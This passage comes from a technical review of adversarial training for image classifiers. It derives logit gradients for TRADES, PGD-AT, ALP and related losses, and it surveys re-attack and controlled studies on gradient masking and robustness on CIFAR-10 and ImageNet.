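Wei and colleagues compute the eigenvector exactly, using a matrix whose size depends on the number of classes instead of the number of pixels. They then take its sign to fit the L-infinity budget, but the sign of the best Euclidean direction is not generally the best change within the L-infinity box. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so the method does not determine whether the change raises or lowers the model's confidence. Their other proposed attack avoids the flat point by maximising cross-entropy plus KL. Its logit weights are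 $(q-y)+(q-p)$, which reduce to the ordinary cross-entropy weights at the clean image.

### Gradients on the logits

Once the attack has finished, training updates the weights to reduce the outer loss. Each update pushes a logit down if the loss's gradient with respect to that logit is positive, and up if it is negative.

For the adversarial logits, write the KL divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)=\sum_k p_k\log p_k-\sum_k p_kz'_k+\log\sum_j e^{z'_j}.$$

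The derivative with respect to $z'_k$ is $q_k-p_k$. Cross-entropy to the true label replaces $p$ with $y$, so its derivative is $q_k-y_k$.

TRADES also sends a gradient through the clean output, because Zhang and colleagues' algorithm differentiates both sides of the matching term. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $p_i$ is $\log(p_i/q_i)+1$, and the derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ if $i=k$ and $-p_ip_k$ otherwise. Multiplying these and summing over $i$ gives the gradient with respect to $z_k$, which is $p_k(\log(p_k/q_k)-\mathrm{KL})$.

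| Loss term | Gradient on the adversarial logits | Gradient on the clean logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on $x'$ | $q-y$ | none |
| KL(clean ‖ adversarial) | $q-p$ | $p_k(\log(p_k/q_k)-\mathrm{KL})$ |
| Squared distance between logits (ALP) | $2(z'-z)$ | $2(z-z')$ |

Suppose an attack has changed the clean output $p$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into $q$ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and class 1 is the true one. The gradient with respect to the adversarial logits is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) for cross-entropy and (−0.3, 0.3, 0) for KL. A descent step on either loss raises the logit of the true class and lowers that of the second class. The KL gradient is smaller, and it is zero for the third class because the attack did not change that class's probability. The whole KL gradient would reach zero once $q$ returned to $p$, while the cross-entropy gradient would stay nonzero until the true class had all the probability.

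If the logits are the logarithms of these probabilities, the gradient of ALP's squared distance is about (−1.12, 1.83, 0) before multiplying by its weight λ. Adding 1 to every adversarial logit would leave $q$ and the KL gradient unchanged, but ALP's gradient would become about (0.88, 3.83, 2), so the pairing term alone would lower the true class's logit too.

The KL gradient on the clean logits is about (0.25, −0.22, −0.02). Following it lowers the true-class logit and raises the wrong one, which pulls the clean output towards the adversarial output. The clean cross-entropy gradient, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), opposes this. At β = 1, the total gradient for the true class is −0.05, so training still raises that logit slightly. At β = 6, the total is about 1.17, so the immediate effect is to lower the logit and make the network less sure of a correct answer. The total changes sign at β of about 1.2.

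Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training treats the clean output as a constant, so its loss does not pull that output toward the adversarial one. They reported in 2015 that treating it this way improved generalisation. TRADES could also treat the clean output as a constant without changing its attack.

The clean-side gradient also has no fixed upper limit, unlike $q-p$, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. For two classes, it is $p_1p_2$ times the difference between the clean and adversarial logit margins. If both clean probabilities are 0.5 and the margins differ by 20, the gradient is 5, and multiplying by β = 6 gives 30. Gradient spikes did occur under TRADES in the repeated training runs discussed later.

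### From logits to weights

A network can't adjust its clean and adversarial logits independently, because both depend on the same weights. In the example with β = 6, the true-class logit's gradient totals 1.17 on the clean side, and the matching term contributes −1.8 on the adversarial side. For a parameter that shifts both logits equally, such as the last layer's bias, these add to about −0.63, so a gradient descent step would still raise the true-class logit on both images.

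The two kinds of objective are also related by a simple identity:

$$q-y=(q-p)+(p-y).$$

The left-hand side is the PGD-AT gradient, and the right-hand side contains the matching gradient and the clean cross-entropy gradient. With β = 1 and the clean output treated as a constant in the matching term, TRADES uses the same two gradients but applies the second at the clean image instead of the adversarial one. If changing the weights affected both images' logits in the same way, TRADES and PGD-AT would make the same weight update for a given adversarial example.

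The identity also bears on attack-specific overfitting. Suppose the attack fails and returns an image with $q=p$, although a better attack would have fooled the network. The matching gradient is then zero, so TRADES has only $p-y$ left at the clean image. PGD-AT has $q-y$ at the returned image, which also equals $p-y$ because $q=p$. Neither gradient pushes the network to make the missed adversarial example easier for the attack to find.

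PGD-AT and TRADES differ in how much the loss falls when the attack fails. In the example, returning $q$ to $p$ would reduce the PGD-AT loss by 0.56 and the TRADES loss by 0.21 at β = 1 or 1.25 at β = 6. A larger β therefore gives a larger loss reduction, but the reduction is the same whether the network hides adversarial examples from the attack or removes them, so the algebra doesn't show which a network will learn.

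### When the clean prediction is wrong

*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) argues that matching gives the network the wrong guidance on images it already misclassifies. The gradients show how far this is true.

If $q$ is still (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and class 1 is still the true class, but the clean output is $p$ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the cross-entropy gradient is still (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1). The KL gradient on the adversarial side is now (0.1, −0.1, 0), so a descent step lowers the logit of the true class and raises the logit of class 2.

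A KL attack can easily produce this situation. In the two-class linear model above, the best KL attack for small budgets even moves a misclassified image towards the correct class.

But the objection is weaker than it looks from the adversarial gradient alone. The KL gradient with respect to the clean logits is about (−0.09, 0.10, 0.00), which pulls the clean output towards the better adversarial one. The clean cross-entropy adds (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1). With β = 6, the total gradient on the true class for a weight change that shifts both images' logits equally is still −0.66, almost the same as for the correctly classified image.

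A label-based attack might instead turn the same clean output into $q$ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The KL gradient on the adversarial side is then (−0.2, 0.2, 0). Training on it pushes towards the true class, but only until that class reaches its clean probability of 0.3, so matching stops too early rather than pushing the wrong way.

### Remedies for misclassified images

Wang and colleagues begin by noting that adversarial examples, strictly defined, exist only for images the network classifies correctly. Their method, MART, multiplies the KL term by $1-p_y$, which is 0.7 for the misclassified image above and 0.3 for the earlier one, so matching is strongest in the cases that worry Dong and colleagues.

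The label-based loss on the adversarial side protects MART. For $q$ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the boosted cross-entropy has a gradient of (−1.3, 1.6, −0.3), and the KL term points the same way. The clean side is less protected because MART has no separate clean cross-entropy term. Its only direct push towards the true label there comes from the factor $1-p_y$, which shrinks as the clean prediction improves. In this example, before multiplying by λ, that push is −0.03 on the true class, while the matching part contributes 0.20 in the wrong direction. MART therefore has to correct the clean prediction mostly through the weights that the clean and adversarial predictions share.

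Dong and colleagues replace the target instead. An inverse adversarial example is a clean image with a small change that *lowers* its classification loss. The network matches its adversarial output to its output on this easier image, $\check p$, and also trains on the label:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\check p\,\Vert\,q).$$

To save time, they keep one such change per class, update it with a single gradient step per batch, and later in training average the model's predictions on the changed images over epochs. If the easier image had the output $\check p$ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the matching gradient for $q$ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) would become (−0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (−0.2, 0.2, 0). The remedy makes matching more like label-based training, because the matching gradient approaches $q-y$ as $\check p$ approaches the true label.

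As evidence of the problem, Dong and colleagues split test images into halves by how easily a network classifies them. In an adversarially trained network, the harder half loses more accuracy as the attack gets stronger. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the harder images were closer to the decision boundary. To show that matching causes the damage, an experiment would have to change only the matching target.

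### Decoupled and generalised KL

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, rewrite the KL divergence so that its two gradients come from separate terms. With $S(\cdot)$ marking quantities that training treats as constants, their decoupled KL loss is

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}S(p_jp_k)\big[(z_j-z_k)-S(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2-\sum_kS(p_k)\log q_k.$$

The first term is a weighted squared error that acts only on the clean logits. The second is a cross-entropy that uses the clean probabilities as soft labels and acts only on the adversarial logits. Together, the two terms have a different value from KL, but Cui and colleagues prove that their combined gradients are identical to KL's.

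This makes TRADES look much more like ALP on the clean side, except that TRADES compares differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. It also weights each pair of classes by $p_jp_k$. For $p$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the weight on the first two classes is 0.14. For a confident output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is below 0.01, and the gradient on the clean logits almost disappears unless the gap between clean and adversarial logits is very large.

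Cui and colleagues see two weaknesses in the squared-error part of the KL loss. It doesn't act on the adversarial logits, so it has no effect when the clean output is treated as a constant, as in virtual adversarial training. Its weights also depend on the network's prediction for a single image, so a wrong prediction gives the wrong class most of the weight. Their generalised KL loss applies the squared error to both the clean and the adversarial logits, makes the weights more even, and computes them from the network's average output for the image's true class. Using the class average brings the label back into the matching term.

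They tested these changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, starting from a strengthened version of TRADES.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error acts on both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

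The first two losses are equivalent, so the gap between them roughly indicates the noise. Letting the squared error act on both sides adds only 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which is hard to separate from that noise. The more even weights add 1.28 points. Class averages, the change aimed at wrong predictions, add 1.6 points of clean accuracy but only 0.21 points of robust accuracy. Wrong clean predictions may therefore reduce TRADES's clean accuracy more than its robustness, although one series of runs isn't enough to establish this.

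### Is TRADES easier to optimise?

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, argue that TRADES is easier to optimise than PGD-AT because it splits one large task into two smaller ones. Their argument uses Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function ψ at one point, $a$, and its tangent drawn from another, $b$:

$$D(a,b)=\psi(a)-\big[\psi(b)+\nabla\psi(b)^\top(a-b)\big].$$

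If ψ is the negative entropy, $\sum_kp_k\log p_k$, this gap is the KL divergence. Wu and colleagues then show that going from the label to the adversarial output in one jump costs at least as much as stopping at a point in between. With two classes, the clean output lies in between whenever the attack has made the true class less likely, so

$$\mathrm{CE}(q,y)\ \ge\ \mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q).$$

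The left-hand side is the PGD-AT loss, and the right-hand side is the TRADES loss with β = 1. Their difference is $\sum_k(y_k-p_k)\log(p_k/q_k)$, which can be used to check other cases. In the first worked example, which has three classes, the PGD-AT loss is 0.92 and the TRADES loss is 0.57, so the inequality also holds there.

The inequality does not hold for every attack once there are three classes. Let $p$ = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and $q$ = (0.49, 0.01, 0.5), with class 1 the true one. The attack barely changes the probability of the true class but roughly swaps those of the other two. The PGD-AT loss is 0.71 and the TRADES loss is 2.57. With two classes, the inequality can also fail if the clean prediction is wrong and a KL attack improves it. At β = 6, the TRADES loss in the first worked example is 1.61, well above the PGD-AT loss.

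Even where the inequality holds, a lower loss isn't necessarily easier to minimise. Halving the PGD-AT loss, for example, would lower it without changing the location of its minimum or the relative size of any gradients. Whether TRADES trains more smoothly is an empirical question, which later experiments test under conditions as extreme as random labels.

Wu and colleagues also claim that networks with higher entropy, meaning less confident outputs, learn robustness better. They compare two-class networks that make the same predictions everywhere within the budget, and prove under further conditions that the less confident one has a lower matching loss. But the two networks are equally robust, because their predictions are the same. Suppose $p$ = (0.7, 0.3) and $q$ = (0.4, 0.6). Halving all the logits reduces the KL divergence from 0.18 to 0.05, and the attack still succeeds. The matching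 loss can therefore fall just because the network becomes less confident. The pull on the clean logits encourages this, although it also works against the very large logits that mask gradients.

Wu and colleagues turn each idea into a training method. One adds an intermediate image from the PGD run and matches the network's outputs on the clean and intermediate images, then on the intermediate and adversarial images. The other rewards high entropy. On CIFAR-10, both methods outperform TRADES against PGD and AutoAttack, so the gain extends beyond the attack used in training. These results support the methods more than the explanation, because both methods also change the gradients that the network receives.

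## Re-attacking trained models: adversarial logit pairing

The gradients do not show whether a network trained by matching removes adversarial examples or only hides them from its training attack. Attacking the trained network again with a stronger attack is one way to find out. Two groups did this to ALP in 2018, and the first result came four months after ALP's publication.

### March 2018: the original claim

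When Kannan and colleagues released ALP in March 2018, no published defence worked on ImageNet against strong white-box attacks. Earlier attempts had error rates of about 99% against multi-step attacks. PGD-AT had held up on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked at ImageNet's scale. Kannan and colleagues trained on 53 machines for about six days.

Besides arguing that labels carry little information, "Adversarial Logit Pairing" predicts that pairing will make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, rather than on the spurious directions that an attack exploits. It also compares pairing to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, except that pairing would transfer knowledge between clean and altered images.

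"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reports each ImageNet network's lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack. All eight were targeted, with a budget of 16/255, and none ran for more than ten steps. ALP kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for M-PGD and 0.7% for ordinary training. The gains on smaller datasets were modest. Accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

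A control experiment by Kannan and colleagues gave an early reason for doubt. In clean logit pairing, the network learns to match its logits on two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, which can't teach it that an altered image resembles its original. Yet on SVHN the method reached 39.1% accuracy under PGD, not far below M-PGD, without training on adversarial examples. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly. This method, logit squeezing, reached 86.4% on MNIST. Both methods added random noise to the training images, and noise alone reached about 25% on MNIST.

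Kannan and colleagues presented the two methods as defences that take little compute and are worth studying. They warned that they had not proved that any of their networks were robust and that future attacks might succeed.

### July 2018: more attack steps

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. The released evaluation ran PGD for 20 steps. Raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, with the same budget of 16/255. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% of them to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

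An undefended network also had an accuracy of about 0% at this budget. PGD needed more steps to reduce the ALP network's accuracy to that level, so ALP only slowed the attack on this network.

To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random one. Near some images, the ALP network's loss was lower and its surface bumpier. PGD climbs this surface, so bumps can slow it or trap it on a local peak.

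Engstrom and colleagues also raised two objections to the training objective. First, ALP includes a loss on clean images, unlike PGD-AT. This can't explain the failure by itself, because M-PGD and TRADES include the same loss. Second, ALP used targeted attacks in training, which don't maximize the loss on the true class. Kannan and colleagues had followed a recommendation to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that the recommendation applied to evaluation, not training.

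In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their paper's figures came from different models, which they had not released. The new attack therefore didn't test the networks behind the 27.9% figure. There was a further mismatch. The paper mainly recommended adding the pairing term to M-PGD, but the released network had trained without any cross-entropy on adversarial images. Its loss was

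$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\lambda\,\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2^2.$$

This version of ALP has no adversarial cross-entropy term, so the label-based bound on robust error doesn't apply to it. Its outer loss has the same structure as the TRADES loss but uses a squared distance between logits instead of KL divergence.

### October 2018: more models and more restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, criticised Engstrom and colleagues for drawing conclusions from a single network trained with adversarial logit pairing. They trained their own networks with and without pairing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which Engstrom and colleagues had not tested.

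Mosbach and colleagues strengthened PGD by searching over combinations of step size and number of steps, and by restarting the attack many times from new random points. They counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. Restarts matter when the loss surface has many peaks. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding one, but 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. For one network trained with clean logit pairing, they plotted the final loss of 10,000 attempts per image. On some images, only certain starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong prediction.

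The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first under the default attack and then under the strongest. The default attack used one start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The strongest used 200 steps and 10,000 starts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starts on the others. The CIFAR-10 figures are so low because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
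|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 1.7 | 12.8 → 0.8 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 → 4.1 | 2.8 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.7 |
| ALP without adversarial cross-entropy | 96.0 → 88.9 | 23.6 → 10.7 | 17.2 → 0.8 |
| M-PGD | 95.6 → 88.2 | 18.6 → 7.3 | 25.1 → 9.4 |
| M-PGD with pairing (full ALP) | 97.2 → 89.9 | 21.8 → 10.5 | 26.3 → 13.5 |
| PGD-AT | 95.2 → 88.0 | 16.0 → 6.7 | 25.5 → 16.3 |
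| PGD-AT with pairing | 96.6 → 85.7 | 19.0 → 6.4 | 25.4 → 16.5 |

Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing gave almost no real robustness on any dataset. For logit squeezing on MNIST, using more and larger attack steps reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and adding restarts removed most of what remained. SPSA, which estimates gradients from score changes, left accuracy at 54.1% with a single start. Avoiding exact gradients doesn't help much if the attack searches the same bumpy loss surface from only one starting point.

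ALP did much better on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, full ALP had 89.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 88.2% for M-PGD. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so this difference is 17 images and could be chance. On CIFAR-10, ALP without adversarial cross-entropy had 10.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.7% for PGD-AT, and was also more accurate on clean images (71.5% against 65.7%).

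On Tiny ImageNet, a model trained with the same loss had only 0.8% accuracy under attack. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a model released by Kannan and colleagues, which had been trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under the default attack, the highest of any network they compared, but fell to 3.6% under the strongest attack, well below that of M-PGD.

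A rough test for attack-specific overfitting is whether pairing increases the drop between the two attacks in the table. The six comparisons for networks that also train on adversarial cross-entropy show no consistent pattern. Adding pairing to PGD-AT increased the drop by 3.7 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, but barely changed it on Tiny ImageNet. Adding it to M-PGD left the drop about the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reduced it by 2.9 points on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may add a little robustness to adversarial training, but could not tell whether the gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface.

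Their plots also show that a distorted loss surface is weak evidence by itself. The MNIST network trained with ALP but without adversarial cross-entropy had a local peak in its loss at the clean image, which could make it hard for PGD to get started. Yet it withstood 10,000 restarts on 88.9% of images.

### Pairing and the size of the logits

Clean logit pairing had suggested that part of ALP's effect might come from smaller logits. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, investigated this by expanding the pairing penalty:

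$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-2\,z^\top z'+\lVert z'\rVert^2.$$

The terms $\lVert z\rVert^2$ and $\lVert z'\rVert^2$ apply logit squeezing to the clean and the adversarial image. The middle term lowers the penalty when the two sets of logits agree. The three terms cancel when the two sets are equal, so shrinking the logits lowers the penalty only when they differ. As with the KL term, this shrinking doesn't change any prediction.

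On CIFAR-10, pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits on clean test images, from 8.31 after PGD-AT to 4.02 after training with pairing. When Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to PGD-AT without pairing, they recovered slightly more than half of pairing's improvement against ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to a network that already used pairing made it worse.

They also checked how much of that improvement was real. Both networks below trained only on adversarial images.

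| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.3% | 48.5% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| SPSA | 45.4% | 46.1% |

The 1,000-step attack that broke ALP on ImageNet hardly affected it here, but SPSA reduced the advantage of pairing from 3.1 points to 0.7. SPSA was stronger than PGD only on the network trained with pairing, which is a sign of masked gradients. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD don't reveal, and that some real gain remains. They ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, so the remaining gain amounts to about seven images.

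Smaller logits do not make a network robust by themselves. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain this with a linear approximation. The smallest change that turns the true class $y$ into another class $k$ is roughly

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{z_y-z_k}{\lVert\nabla z_y-\nabla z_k\rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the true class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. Halving all the logits halves both, so the required change stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both, but the denominator much more. They hoped logit squeezing could produce the same effect without the computation needed to generate adversarial examples.

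Shafahi and colleagues' results depended on adding noise to the training images. With logit squeezing but no noise, accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 0%. With noise, a CIFAR-10 network kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The advantage disappeared under a 1,000-step attack, which reduced accuracy to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues describe this drop as slight and argue that the method remains useful against weaker attackers.

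Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, tested logit squeezing with stronger attacks. They used squeezing to train two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images only. The networks' accuracy was 20.1% and 30.2% under Square, a random-search attack, but 0.0% under a targeted version of PGD with automatic step sizes and five restarts. A network can therefore keep some accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients and still have no robustness. Adding squeezing to adversarial training raised accuracy under the targeted attack from 46.1% to 47.4% on the smaller network and lowered it from 51.6% to 51.4% on the larger one.

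Label smoothing follows a similar pattern. It replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly smaller number and divides the rest among the other classes. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way on clean images kept 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 7.2% under 1,000 steps. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that larger steps, restarts and different starting points help break such networks. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), label smoothing can mask gradients even in networks trained on adversarial examples. Gradient masking is therefore not limited to matching objectives, since label smoothing compares the output with a target derived from the label.

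The bumpy loss surfaces are a more plausible cause, and the success of restarts fits that explanation. Very large logits masked the gradients of one published CIFAR-10 network until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, but large logits can't be the cause here because these networks have small ones.

### Which part of the training failed?

Adversarial training could work on ImageNet in 2018, despite the 3.9% for M-PGD, so the dataset's difficulty doesn't by itself explain ALP's failure there. In December of that year, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reported 49.7% for a label-based network under ten-step PGD with the same budget. A deeper version reached 52.5%, and still had 39.2% after 2,000 steps. These networks trained only on adversarial images, generated with a 30-step attack. Their architecture and other details differed from those of Kannan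 and colleagues, so the numbers don't directly compare the losses. But they show that the original baseline was far below what label-based training could achieve, which made ALP's gain look more impressive than it was.

The same networks also trained with targeted attacks, so targeting alone doesn't make training fail, though it may do some harm. In Mosbach and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, switching from targeted to untargeted training attacks raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9% for M-PGD and from 13.5% to 20.1% for full ALP. The switch lowered PGD-AT's accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%, but the resulting network classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly, so its training had largely failed. ALP without adversarial cross-entropy stayed below 2% with either kind of training attack.

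The missing cross-entropy is a more plausible cause on Tiny ImageNet, where adding it to the pairing loss raised robust accuracy from 0.8% to 13.5%. Adding it made almost no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so leaving it out isn't always harmful. Pairing itself can help, since adding it to M-PGD on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%.

Later tests of ALP with adversarial cross-entropy found neither a collapse nor a clear benefit. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) compared ALP and PGD-AT on the same CIFAR-10 architecture at the usual perturbation budget. Under 500-step PGD, ALP had 50.1% accuracy and PGD-AT had 51.6%. Under an attack on the network's internal features, ALP had 49.6% and PGD-AT had 52.4%. On CIFAR-100, *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports 21.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for ALP and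 23.1% for TRADES.

A successful re-attack can prove that a network's reported robustness is too high, as Engstrom and colleagues did for the released ImageNet model and Mosbach and colleagues did for several others. A re-attack can't show which part of the training was responsible, because each released network has a fixed combination of training attack, outer loss, architecture and data. Critics later raised the same suspicion about TRADES, and only controlled comparisons can settle it.

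## Controlled comparisons: changing the loss and holding the rest fixed

If matching outputs makes a network overfit to the attack used in training, TRADES should show the problem at least as clearly as ALP, because it uses no label on the adversarial example. The direct test is to train two networks that differ only in their loss and evaluate both against the same strong attacks. The best-known comparison of TRADES with PGD-AT changed several things besides the loss.

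### The original result

Zhang and colleagues reported that a TRADES network with β = 6 kept 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-AT network. Both were WRN-34-10 models, which are wide residual networks with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. With 1,000 PGD steps, TRADES still kept 56.43%, so it did not fail the way ALP had on ImageNet. On MNIST the two methods were nearly equal, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD-AT.

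The 9.6-point lead on CIFAR-10 is hard to attribute to the loss. The TRADES network classified 84.92% of clean images correctly and the PGD-AT network 87.30%, so TRADES traded some clean accuracy for robustness. With β = 1, TRADES also beat PGD-AT on clean images (88.64%), but its lead under PGD was only 2.1 points. TRADES also trained against a ten-step attack, while PGD-AT used seven steps.

The length of training also differed. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tabulated the settings behind 21 methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. The released TRADES code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after it cuts the learning rate, so it avoids much of the robust overfitting that sets in later.

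The PGD-AT baseline was also weak. Pang and colleagues trained their own PGD-AT network with the same architecture, changing ordinary training settings but not the loss. It classified 86.07% of images correctly without an attack and 56.60% under ten-step PGD with five restarts. This robust accuracy almost equals the headline result for TRADES, which was measured under a slightly different attack.

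### The same network under the same attacks

Gowal and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison. They used PGD-AT, TRADES and MART to train a WRN-28-10, a somewhat shallower network with 36 million parameters. All three methods used ten attack steps, the same optimiser and the same 200-epoch schedule. For every run, they kept the weights that did best under 40-step PGD on held-out images.

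Their final test combined three attacks. Two were the automatic versions of PGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn, and they ran it with 200 steps and ten restarts. They also repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, with extra images | Robust, with extra images |
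|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES leads PGD-AT by 1.11 points without the extra images and by 1.04 with them. The PGD-AT rows average ten runs, whose robust accuracy varied by about ±0.25, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. For TRADES and MART, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one with the better validation score. If TRADES varies as much as PGD-AT, that choice would add little more than 0.1 points to its result. MART's lead disappears when the extra images are added.

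Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error, and TRADES improves on PGD-AT by reducing boundary error. Without extra images, PGD-AT misclassifies 15.2% of images when clean and another 34.1% only under attack. For TRADES, the figures are 17.3% and 30.8%. TRADES therefore removes 3.2 points of boundary error and adds 2.1 points of natural error, which is roughly the trade-off its objective was designed to make.

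### Swapping the attack and the outer loss separately

Switching from PGD-AT to TRADES changes both the attack and the outer loss. Gowal and colleagues separated the two changes by training models with every combination of two outer losses and three attack losses. The attack losses were cross-entropy, KL, and the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

In each pair of robust accuracies in the table below, the first is under a weaker attack (40-step PGD on the margin loss) and the second is under the full set of attacks.

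| Attack loss | Outer loss | Robust | Robust, extra images | Clean | Clean, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | PGD-AT | 53.87 → 50.80 | 61.46 → 58.41 | 84.85 | 90.93 |
| Cross-entropy | TRADES | 54.19 → 52.76 | 61.25 → 58.98 | 83.01 | 89.12 |
| KL | PGD-AT | 50.67 → 48.53 | 59.49 → 56.89 | 88.21 | 91.86 |
| KL | TRADES | 53.85 → 51.91 | 61.11 → 59.45 | 82.74 | 88.36 |
| Margin | PGD-AT | 54.72 → 48.79 | 61.53 → 55.18 | 85.12 | 90.01 |
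| Margin | TRADES | 54.47 → 51.28 | 61.37 → 57.82 | 81.60 | 86.88 |

The TRADES outer loss gives robust accuracy 0.6 to 3.4 points higher under the full set of attacks, for every attack loss and with or without extra images.

The KL attack contributes much less than the outer loss. Without extra images, putting a cross-entropy attack into TRADES raises its robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76%, the best result in that column. Putting a KL attack into PGD-AT lowers its robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.53%. The 1.11-point lead of standard TRADES over PGD-AT therefore combines a 1.96-point gain from the outer loss with a 0.85-point drop from using the KL attack instead of cross-entropy. With the extra images, TRADES does 0.47 points better with the KL attack than with cross-entropy, but the KL attack still lowers PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 1.5 points.

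A plausible reason that PGD-AT loses robustness is that a KL attack can push a misclassified image towards the correct label. Training on such an image with the label-based loss does little to improve robustness. The rise in clean accuracy from 84.85% to 88.21% is consistent with this explanation, because training against a weaker attack usually reduces clean accuracy less.

In all six comparisons in the grid, networks trained with the TRADES outer loss lose less accuracy than those trained with the label-based loss when the attack gets stronger. With a cross-entropy attack and no extra images, for example, the drop is 1.4 points for TRADES and 3.1 for the label-based loss. If matching caused attack-specific overfitting, the TRADES networks should lose more.

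Gowal and colleagues did not report accuracy under the KL attack, so the table doesn't show how much lower standard TRADES's accuracy is under the other attacks than under the one it was trained on. But a network that had learned to resist only KL attacks should already do badly under PGD on the margin loss, and standard TRADES scores about the same as standard PGD-AT under that attack.

Swapping the outer loss also doesn't isolate the matching term, because TRADES computes the cross-entropy on the clean example instead of the adversarial one. The grid measures both changes together. A stricter test would include the clean cross-entropy in both losses, give the adversarial term the same weight, and change only whether the adversarial output is trained to match the label or the clean output.

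### Where gradient masking appeared

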